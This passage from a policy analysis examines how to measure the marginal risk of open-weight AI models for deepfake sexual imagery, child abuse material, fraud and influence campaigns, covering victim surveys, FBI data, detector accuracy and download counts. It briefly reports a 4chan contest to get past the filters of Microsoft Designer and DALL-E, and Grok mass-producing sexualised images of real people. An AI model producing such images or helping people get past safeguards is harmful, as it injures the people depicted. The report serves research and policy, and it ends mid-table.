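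People's predictions of what they would do are no substitute for data from victims. In Thorn's survey, more than half of non-victims expected they would go to the police, two and a half times the share of victims who did.

### Cases that reach the news

NTIA wrote that precise estimates are challenging to produce, partly because of poor reporting, citing only Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024, a yearly collection of statistics on AI. The Index takes its count of harmful events from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. They file all the articles about one event under a single incident.

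The 2024 edition of the Index counted 123 incidents for 2023, about a third more than in the year before, and the next edition counted 233 for 2024. The 2024 edition offered wider use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse as explanations for the growth. It added that tracking improves as awareness grows, so earlier incidents may be missing from the record. NTIA presumably had this caution in mind.

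The database counts all kinds of AI harm, from car crashes to wrongful arrests, yet UNICEF's estimate of how many children in nine countries had sexual images of them faked is nearly 5,000 times the database's worldwide count for 2024. UNICEF's figure is a number of victims, while the database counts incidents. An incident is an event that a journalist chose to report, and it may have one victim or thousands. The fake images of Taylor Swift can count as one incident, and so can a case at a single school that the local paper covers.

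Press coverage depends little on how common a harm is. A famous victim makes news, but an unknown one usually does so only if a family, a school or the police talk to a reporter, and many victims of sexual imagery don't want publicity. The press also favours novelty, so the fiftieth case of pupils making fake nudes of classmates may not get a headline even locally, although the first was national news. The number of reported incidents could therefore level off while the abuse keeps growing, or jump because newspapers have hired reporters to cover AI.

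This kind of selection probably tilts the record towards closed models as well. A journalist can name a well-known company's chatbot and ask the company for comment. If an image came from a modified copy of a downloaded model, the journalist has no company to call and is likely to report only that someone used "AI". The database is still useful for showing that a type of harm occurs, often long before anyone has surveyed it. But because its entries are not a sample, neither its total nor its growth can be scaled up to a rate.

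### What victims say they lost

Fraud seems easier to count, because losses are measured in dollars and victims have a motive to report them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) were "AI Related", and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

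The label is a descriptor, a tag that can be added to a complaint alongside a type of crime such as extortion or identity theft. It is new, and the report's tables for victims over 60 mark it as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses, more than two thirds of the total, from only 4,356 complaints. The average loss was about $145,000, so a few hundred more such complaints would noticeably change the national figure.

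The FBI describes these as complaints "reporting AI-related information" and titles the tables that break them down "AI References". The count therefore seems to depend on whether a complaint mentions AI, not on whether criminals used it. A victim who chatted for weeks with a language model may believe the messages came from a person and so not mention AI. A fake fund that advertises AI trading software could be counted even if people wrote all its messages.

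The FBI argues that AI is involved far more often than victims notice, citing losses of more than $8 billion to investment scams of all kinds. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the numbers. The gap between that total and the $632 million linked to AI would also exist if most investment scammers used no AI.

Some scammers certainly have means other than AI. According to the FBI, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If such a gang starts using a chatbot to write its messages, its victims' losses may become AI-related without growing. The $893 million is the total loss in complaints that mention AI. The amount AI added to fraud could be much smaller, if the scammers would have taken the same money without it, or larger, if victims often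 failed to notice that AI was used.

A consumer group has tried to correct for complaints that victims never file. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of the "true" cost of online crime in 2025, which was $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The larger numbers come from the FBI's data, and simple division suggests how:

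| | Reported to the FBI | Federation's estimate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All online crime | $20.88 billion | $148.2 billion | 7.1 |
| Crime involving cryptocurrency | $11.37 billion | $80.7 billion | 7.1 |
| AI-related crime | $0.893 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.1 |

The Federation appears to have multiplied all the FBI's loss figures by 7.1, which amounts to assuming that victims report about 14% of their losses. The $6.3 billion is therefore a scaled-up FBI figure and contains no new information about AI. beSpacific writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's total already includes the complaints with an AI tag, so the $6.3 billion must be part of the $148.2 billion.

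A single multiplier also works poorly for AI. It allows for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved. And there is no reason to expect the same reporting rate for a company that wired $200,000 after a call in its director's cloned voice and a pensioner who lost $300 to a fake charity.

Dollar losses are nearly useless for measuring the harm from sexual imagery. The FBI counted 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of $9,866, and 763 complaints about AI-related harassment and stalking, with losses of $1.4 million. A ranking of AI harms by reported losses would put the abuse of children near the bottom. Reported losses of zero can also mislead. The 16 AI-related ransomware complaints show no losses, but the FBI notes that victims sometimes leave out the amount and that its figures usually exclude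 lost business and repairs.

### Whether new reporting laws will help

These sources all depend on what victims notice or journalists choose to cover, so a legal duty to report AI incidents seems likely to improve on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

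These duties will capture very little of the harm that people do with downloaded models. California's definition of an incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and models that escape or deceive their developers. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event. The definition does not cover faked nude images or the use of a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. Image generators are also much smaller than frontier language models. The largest version of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, had about 3 billion parameters when NTIA wrote its report. Models of that kind almost certainly fall below the computing threshold.

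The law also puts the main reporting duty on the developer, who cannot monitor downloaded weights and so will usually learn of an incident from the news or the police, if at all. One of the law's categories covers injuries resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, which makes little sense for weights the developer has already published. Members of the public can report critical incidents too, but they would have to know which model was involved.

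The law could matter for the rarest and worst outcomes, because the developer of a large open-weight model would have to report a major cyberattack if investigators traced it to the model. The older duty to report child abuse imagery covers more of the everyday harms, because it applies to the services where images appear as well as to the companies that build the models.

### No record of the model

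None of these sources records which model someone used, and victims can rarely tell. People who make deepfake nudes might know more. Thorn asked the 24 young people in its survey who admitted making them of others which websites, platforms or apps they had used. They named specialised AI apps, but also general photo editors such as Photoshop and services for sharing pictures.

Even an honest survey answer about which tool was used identifies an app, not the model behind it. NTIA noted that developers have built "nudifying" apps on open models, so a teenager who pays for such an app may be using an open model without having downloaded anything. Another app with a similar name might send its requests to a closed model. Fraud victims know even less, because they only receive a message or hear a voice on the phone.

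Researchers can avoid this problem when the model is built into the platform. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined public conversations on the social network X in which users asked its chatbot, Grok, for images. An automated detector flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations as ones where Grok had fulfilled a request for sexual images of real people. The researchers checked each of these by hand and judged 1,526 to be likely cases, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of them, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented.

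This is a misuse rate for a named model, with a known denominator. It covers only public requests, and people may ask for worse in private. Still, nobody has an equivalent figure for an open-weight model that people run at home.

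## Finding out whether AI made an image, and which model

Researchers could measure how often people misuse Grok because users make many of their requests to it in public. But most abusive images reach investigators as files with no record of where they came from. Investigators then have to work out whether AI made the image and, if so, which model. They often fail at each step, and they are more likely to miss the use of an open-weight model than a closed one.

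### Telling an AI image from a photograph

Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff at NCMEC labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-made. The companies that submitted the files labelled just over 11,000. If the staff's labels are correct, the companies marked at most about 7% of these files. Much of the gap probably exists because companies rarely check. The full number is unlikely to be only 158,000, since NCMEC's staff can label only files they look at and recognise as AI-made.

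Even specialists can't always tell whether AI made an image. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts recognise some AI images as synthetic only because they know the victims. An analyst who has seen images of a child's abuse for years can tell that the scene in a new picture never happened. This doesn't work for a child the analysts have never seen, or for one who doesn't exist, so a realistic fake of either may be counted as a photograph in the statistics. The Foundation counted 8,029 AI-made images and videos showing realistic abuse in 2025, and that number probably leaves out some of the most convincing fakes.

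Labelling a real photograph as AI-made is arguably worse than the reverse, because the police may then not look for a child who is in danger. A careful analyst might therefore leave doubtful files unlabelled, which would further lower the count of AI-made images.

Some files are also hard to classify even when everyone knows their history. The Foundation has seen offenders use AI to sharpen old, low-resolution abuse photographs. Its definition of AI-made material includes anything created "with assistance from" generative AI, but another organisation could reasonably count a sharpened photograph as a photograph. The two would then publish different totals for the same files.

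### How detectors perform on real cases

Detection software could check far more files than people can. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-made items it flags, and its specificity is the share of other items it doesn't flag. Many detectors get close to perfect scores on academic test sets.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on circulating material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection contained 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. One of its main measures was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Three open-source image detectors had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the test data from their original publications,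 but between 0.52 and 0.56 on the new images. One of them caught 99.9% of the fakes but also labelled 99% of the genuine images as fake.

Commercial tools did much better, although none reached 90% accuracy for any kind of media. The two most accurate image tools caught 79% and 71% of the fakes, and 97% and 99% of the images they flagged were fake. Those last two percentages would be lower where fakes are rarer than in the test, in which 61% of the images were fake. The results imply that the tools wrongly flagged about 4% and 1% of the genuine images. If only 2% of the images uploaded to a platform were AI-made, about 70% of the first tool's flags and 45% of the second's would be wrong.

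Some tools may do better on particular kinds of fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that one commercial product, Reality Defender, was 93.5% accurate on political deepfakes. But accuracy combines false positives and false negatives in one number, and a researcher needs the two error rates separately to correct a count.

Detectors also become outdated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six systems on 10,866 AI-made images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions. The images came from posts on X to which volunteers had attached a correction, called a Community Note. All six systems caught a smaller share of the newer AI images. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can analyse images, fell from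 82% to 62%. The share of real images wrongly flagged as AI-made stayed fairly stable.

Keyword searches and Gemma 3 assigned the labels in this test, and a manual check confirmed 91% of the labels for AI-made images. Gemma's role in the labeling may have given it an advantage, but that doesn't obviously explain why the other five systems got worse too.

If a detector catches a smaller share of AI-made images over time, it can hide a real increase in how common they are. Suppose the share of AI-made images on a platform doubled between early 2023 and late 2025, and a researcher used RINE throughout. The number of AI images it caught per thousand uploads would rise by only about 5%.

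The newest test produced even lower detection rates. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence of a public event, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught between 16% and 38% of the AI images. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, had the best overall result, catching 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the systems answered "real". The general-purpose models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better at slower, more expensive settings.

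Partial edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the original photographs for 20 of the edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most systems judged both versions real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard was gone, and no system judged both versions correctly. "Nudifying" apps also alter existing photographs, but they change much more of the picture, so their images may be easier to detect.

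| Test | System | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandra and colleagues | Two best commercial image tools | 79% and 71% | about 4% and 1% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | B-Free | 53% | 28% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 2% |
| Yu and colleagues | B-Free | 36% | 3% |

General-purpose models succeed partly by using facts about the world. Kimi-K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. The models also used captions and watermarks. When the researchers cropped 126 images to remove the surrounding material, GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate fell from 62% to 34%. Knowledge of public events doesn't help a model judge an intimate picture of a private person, just as knowledge of past victims doesn't help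 the Foundation's analysts judge a picture of a new one.

The tests depend on outside knowledge too. Yu and colleagues accepted an AI image only if they had evidence of its origin, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. Chandra and colleagues searched for original sources and fact-checks, and excluded images they couldn't classify. When their team leader rechecked 269 images, the two reviewers disagreed in 9% of cases about whether the image could be classified, but when both classified an image, they always agreed on whether it was real or fake. The tests therefore measure sensitivity only to fakes that people have already exposed. Sensitivity to other fakes is unknown and probably lower.

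### Correcting a count for a detector's errors

An imperfect detector can still provide a good estimate of how common AI images are, if the researcher knows its error rates. Medical screening tests raise the same problem, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for them in 1978. Let p be the true share of images that are AI-made, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The detector flags a share Se of the AI images and a share 1 − Sp of all the others. The total share flagged, a, is therefore:

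a = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (a + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose 2% of the images on a platform are AI-made, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, which is better than most of the systems above. It correctly flags 1.8% of all images and wrongly flags another 2.94%, so a is 4.74%. A researcher who reported this raw figure would report more than twice the true share. The formula recovers the true share, since (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87 is 2%.

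But the researcher has to get the specificity almost exactly right. The table shows what happens if the researcher assumes 0.97 and the true value is slightly different:

| True specificity | Share flagged | Estimate if the researcher assumes 0.97 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 5.72% | 3.1% |
| 0.97 | 4.74% | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 3.76% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.78% | −0.3% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by more than half, and an error of two points can make it negative. Specificity matters so much because 98% of the images are not AI-made. The same kind of imbalance filled Amazon's scans with false matches. Errors in sensitivity matter less. If the researcher assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 and the true value were 0.80, the estimate would be 1.8%, close to the true 2%.

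Nobody knows the specificity of these detectors to within one percentage point. B-Free wrongly flagged 20 of the 638 photographs (3.1%) in *WildAIGC-Bench*. With a sample this small, its true rate on such photographs could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. It wrongly flagged 28% of the real images from X. Some of those images may have been mislabeled, but probably too few to explain a ninefold difference. Specificity evidently depends on which photographs people upload, so a value measured on one collection may not apply to another.

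A researcher could measure it directly by having experts classify a random sample of the platform's images. This would work for pictures of public events, but experts often cannot check the answer for intimate images of unknown people, and any mistakes they made would carry over into the correction.

The problem is much smaller when AI-made images are common. If half the files in a collection are AI-made, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimate from 50% to 50.6%. Detectors are therefore more useful for sorting files that someone already suspects than for estimating how much AI material a whole platform contains.

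### Traces in the file

An investigator who knows that AI made an image may also find evidence in the file of which model made it. Some developers add a watermark, which can be a visible logo, like the one on videos from OpenAI's Sora, or a hidden pattern that only software can read. The Internet Watch Foundation has found that an AI image's metadata, which is text stored alongside the picture, sometimes lists the model and software that made it. Generators also leave slight statistical patterns in the pixels, often called fingerprints, which a classifier can learn to match to particular models.

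All three kinds of evidence are easy to lose. Cropping removes a visible watermark, and the Foundation says that metadata "can often be stripped entirely". Compression and screenshots can weaken a fingerprint, and a classifier can usually identify only models that were covered in its training. Watermarks are also less dependable on open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can mark every image before the user receives it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that people who run a model locally may be able to remove its watermark. Images from open-weight models are therefore likely to be harder to trace.

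People who identify an image as AI-made rarely name the model that made it. Chrysidis and colleagues found that only 9.5% of Community Notes on AI-made images mentioned a specific AI system. The share that attributed the image to a system is lower still, because some notes mention a chatbot only as the tool their writer used to check the image. Grok accounted for 47% of the mentions, and many notes linked to one of its replies as evidence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney were also mentioned often. All four are commercial services. Stable Diffusion and Flux, the best-known families of open-weight image models, were not among the systems named most often.

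Even with complete metadata, it can be unclear which model to blame for an image. People often customise open image models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new weights in a small add-on file. An image may therefore come from one developer's base model combined with someone else's add-on. To estimate the base model's marginal risk, a researcher would have to ask whether the add-on's creator could have built a similar one for another model, and the image file contains no information about that.

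### What providers can see

The developer of a closed model can often skip this investigation because it has records of its users' requests. OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since early 2024. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the October 2026 report, which shows how much a provider can learn.

The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI could tell that they wrote mostly in Russian and hid their location with virtual private networks. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI traced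 nearly 100 articles under those names in roughly a dozen outlets from July 2025 to October 2026.

OpenAI could also see how the Russian operators described their own work. They appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI investigated the successes the two operations claimed in such reports and found that stories placed in established news outlets had apparently reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

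This is far better evidence than a fake image with no known origin. It also has some bearing on marginal risk. OpenAI concluded that the operations closely resembled complex influence campaigns from before AI, except that they used AI "to make some of the workflows easier". Much of the research centre's published material seemed to be the employees' original work, so a good part of both campaigns might have gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in concluding this about its own product, but the details it published support the conclusion.

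However, the reports can't provide a misuse rate, because they cover only the campaigns that OpenAI found and decided to publish. One example is OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), which describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Nobody knows how many campaigns OpenAI missed.

A provider's records also cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' or developers' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos. If the operators used an open-weight video model, the case would appear in a report about ChatGPT, with no record of the model that made the videos. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title also notes that such operations may use different models at different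 stages.

The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with it on their own computers. The misuse reports that AI companies publish would therefore be almost entirely about closed models, even if most misuse involved open ones.

### What a download count measures

The closest data we have to usage figures for open-weight models are the download counts that hosting sites publish. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute used these counts to study models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022.

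The tag's name is misleading because some of the models depicted people with little fame, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a closer study of about 2,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models, and one user had uploaded 975 of them.

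These are some of the best figures available on this use of open-weight models, but the researchers acknowledge that the sites' data can't show how much NCII people generate. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. One person may download many models, or share a single download with a group. Some users will make ordinary portraits or jokes, which are not intimate imagery but may still be objectionable without consent.

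Suppose that one download in a hundred leads to a single abusive image. The 14.9 million downloads would then mean 149,000 images. If one in ten leads to 50 images, the total is 74.5 million, which is 500 times as many. (Both assumptions are invented, and nothing in the download data favours either one.)

The models' descriptions don't narrow this range much. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to be vague about what a model was for. Hawkins and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to generate images with the models, so they couldn't check how many would produce sexual content.

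Hosts are also hard to compare because Civitai publishes a model's lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face publishes downloads for the past month. In the closer study, models of real people had 1.48 million downloads on Civitai and about 78,000 a month on Hugging Face. These numbers can't be added together or used to work out how much bigger one site's role is. The same model may also be on both sites.

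Unlike most other evidence, download counts identify the base model. In the closer study, Civitai's models of real people had 759,000 downloads for those based on Stable Diffusion and 722,000 for those based on Flux. Flux had come out only in August 2024, so it had nearly caught up within five months. These counts show which open-weight model people chose, but not how many of them would have used Stable Diffusion if Flux had not existed.

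The counts also cover only public sites. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce realistic images of minors. But in December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found 202 models for making abuse imagery on a single dark web forum, some of which could reproduce the likeness of identified victims. A public site that enforces its rules well will host fewer such models, but the trade can continue elsewhere.

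### Which tools offenders prefer

Evidence from offenders points in the opposite direction from the providers' reports. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for people who generate child abuse imagery, because these systems run locally, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud-based services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that a company could keep their data and link it to them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services for this purpose.

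This is strong evidence about the people on those forums. They have no obvious reason to mislead each other about which tools are safe for them, and their reasoning makes sense, since AI companies do report users to NCMEC. Providers' figures are a poor guide to this group because the more an offender fears detection, the less likely he is to use a service that could detect him.

But members of dark web forums are probably more careful and more technically skilled than most people who make abusive images. The Foundation also describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said someone had used nudifying apps on pictures of them. Investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the images. Teenagers like these are unlikely to have compared services' data-retention policies. OpenAI also files a large number of reports with NCMEC, which shows that many people are not put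 off by monitoring.

The two main sources describe different groups of people. Companies see users who don't know or care that someone may be watching, and the Foundation sees offenders who discuss their methods in places its analysts can reach. Neither can determine what share of all abusive images comes from open-weight models. The Foundation says it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI-made abuse material, because offenders keep models and data on offline devices or exchange them over encrypted networks. It expects that significantly more models have been fine-tuned for abuse than monitoring can show.

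Recorded cases could badly understate the share of abusive images made with open-weight models. As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 abusive images with closed models and 4,000 with open-weight ones. The closed providers detect half of theirs, which gives 500 recorded cases. People find 5% of the open-weight images and identify the model, which gives 200. Open-weight models then account for 29% of the recorded cases but 80% of the images. To correct for this, a researcher would need both detection rates, and nobody knows either.

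## Choosing what to compare an open model with

Even with a complete record of which model made every abusive image, a researcher would know only how many harmful acts people carried out with open-weight models. To measure marginal risk, the researcher also has to estimate how many of those acts would have happened in the baseline, the comparison case without the release. Different baselines give very different answers for the same model, and studies of misuse often leave the baseline out.

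### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues designed their six-step framework to expose gaps of this kind. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and an analyst applies it to one type of misuse at a time:

1. Threat identification: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that might be. A lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government.
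2. Existing risk: how much of this harm there is without open models.
3. Existing defences: what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence: how far people could strengthen the defences, possibly with the help of open models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what the analyst has taken for granted and what could change.

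Describing the existing risk and defences keeps an analyst from blaming open models for harm that was already there. For example, an open language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk, and an email filter can catch a scam message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that, besides the world as it is, analysts also consider hypothetical baselines, such as releasing the same model only through a programming interface. An analyst who makes this comparison has to check how well the safeguards on closed models work in practice, because people sometimes get around those too.

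The team then applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse that researchers had linked to open models. Only one of the seven, on CSAM, covered all six steps. Four contained no evidence of marginal risk at all:

| Type of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap in that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
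| Malware | None | Any comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of distribution, and whether the content works |
| Biological weapons | None | Any comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| NCII | Partial | Any comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| CSAM | Full | None noted |

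Kapoor and colleagues picked studies that discussed openness but didn't require them to compare open models with anything, so some failed a test they weren't designed to meet. The team accepts that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. One study per type of misuse is too few to judge a whole field.

Even the study that passes every step of the framework, published by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, doesn't give a number for marginal risk. They found that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of this came from Stable Diffusion models. They also explained why such images would burden moderators and police. But their findings don't show how many of the images would have existed without Stable Diffusion.

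### Two verdicts from the same framework

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two types of misuse themselves. One was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to search other software for security flaws. They judged that open models added little risk here because attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it fails, and free kits such as Metasploit. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose.

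Keeping a model closed would not have helped much either. Programmers routinely look for flaws in code, so a model developer who monitors requests can't easily tell attackers from defenders. When the researchers showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, both pointed out the flaw. Defenders can use such models too, and they have better access to their own systems. The conclusion depends on defenders continuing to have the best tools and investing in using them. It also dates from early 2024, when open models were much weaker at this work than they are now.

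In the other analysis, the team found considerable marginal risk from digitally altered NCII. Photoshop and simple face-swapping programs already existed, but once someone shares an open model fine-tuned to depict a particular person, people without any expertise can use it. Defence is also harder because it isn't feasible to stop such small image models from spreading, although hosting sites can remove models tailored to NCII and social networks can take down the images.

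The two conclusions differ mainly because their baselines differ. An attacker looking for software flaws already had free tools for much of the work, and could usually get help from closed models too. Someone who wanted to make a fake sexual image of a particular person had to learn photo editing or get past a closed model's safeguards.

The authors admit that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the marginal risk against the benefits of release or the cost of holding a model back. It covers only known types of misuse. It can help identify where model developers, hosting sites and social networks need to work together, but it can't ensure that they do. It also limits measurement because it requires an analyst to choose a baseline but doesn't determine which one is right.

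### One open model, three baselines

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. In an invented example, people commit 1,000 harmful acts with an open image model over a year. Without the model, 400 of these acts would have happened through a closed service, 300 with older editing software, and 300 not at all. The marginal risk is therefore 300 acts.

Now suppose the closed services improve their safeguards, so that only 100 of the 400 acts would get through. If the people behind the other 300 would give up, the baseline falls to 400 acts and the open model's marginal risk rises to 600. If half of them would use editing software instead, the marginal risk is 450.

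In a third version, an equally good open model is already available for download. Most people would use that one, so only 50 acts would depend on the new release.

| Baseline | Acts that would still happen | Marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed services as they are, plus older software | 700 | 300 |
| Stricter closed services, plus older software | 400 | 600 |
| An equal open model already available | 950 | 50 |

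In every row, the open model is the same and people do 1,000 harmful acts with it. A company raises the marginal risk of everyone else's open models when it makes its closed service safer, and lowers it when it is careless. Making the closed service safer prevents no harm while the open model is available, because the people the company turns away can use the open model instead.

All three answers are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A government deciding whether open image models as a group need rules would use the 300 or the 600. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model would use the 50. NTIA's conditions also lead to the 50, because they excluded the risk from models already in circulation. For the same reason, the 50 doesn't prove that open models as a group do little harm.

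Developers who test their own models also have to choose what to compare them with. When OpenAI prepared an open-weight release in 2025, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what the model would add to existing technology, because it could do little after publication. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests. This version of o3 served as an upper limit on what an attacker might get out of a closed model.

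Using o3 without its safeguards as a baseline makes the new model's marginal risk look smaller, since real users of o3 faced those safeguards. OpenAI tested the three rival models without further training them for misuse, which an attacker could do. This makes the baseline too weak and the marginal risk look larger. There is no reason to expect these two opposite effects to cancel out.

### The Taylor Swift images

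For sexual imagery, the closed tools in the baseline have changed within weeks. In late January 2024, AI-made sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, they came from the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, a closed Microsoft image tool. Microsoft added protections after 404 Media's first report. That report, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, described the link more cautiously, stating that "at least one tool" the Telegram group used was Microsoft's.

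Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a contest on 4chan. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes daily competitions, over several weeks, to get past the filters of popular image services, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. An open model without filters would have been no use for this contest, so it seems wrong to assume that the contestants would all have made the same images with Stable Diffusion if the filters had held, although some might have.

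For at least a few weeks in early 2024, someone who wanted a sexual image of a celebrity could get one from a free closed service, so an open model added less risk than it would have if the service's filters had worked. Microsoft's changes then presumably raised the marginal risk of open models for this type of image, although no one outside the company can say by how much.

### Grok in January 2026

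Two years later, a closed service produced sexual images on a far larger scale. In late December 2025, X began letting users ask Grok to alter photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

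The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from a period of about 11 days and used an AI tool to classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. The tool classed 12,995 of the images (65%) as sexualised and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of likely children. CCDH scaled these results up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, which gave an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of likely children.

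These totals are more exact than a sample can support. Sampling error would change the larger total by only about 30,000 in either direction. It matters more for the images of children, because the 101 cases in the sample are consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the AI tool add further uncertainty.

The more serious objections concern what CCDH counted. Its definition of a sexualised image included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. A user who asked Grok to change the background of her own beach photograph could also have added to the total. Belanger (2026) therefore warned in *Asking Grok to delete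 fake nudes may force victims to sue* that the figure might be inflated. The 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, so the number that count as NCII must be lower.

Others counted different things and got different results:

| Who counted | When | What counted | Result |
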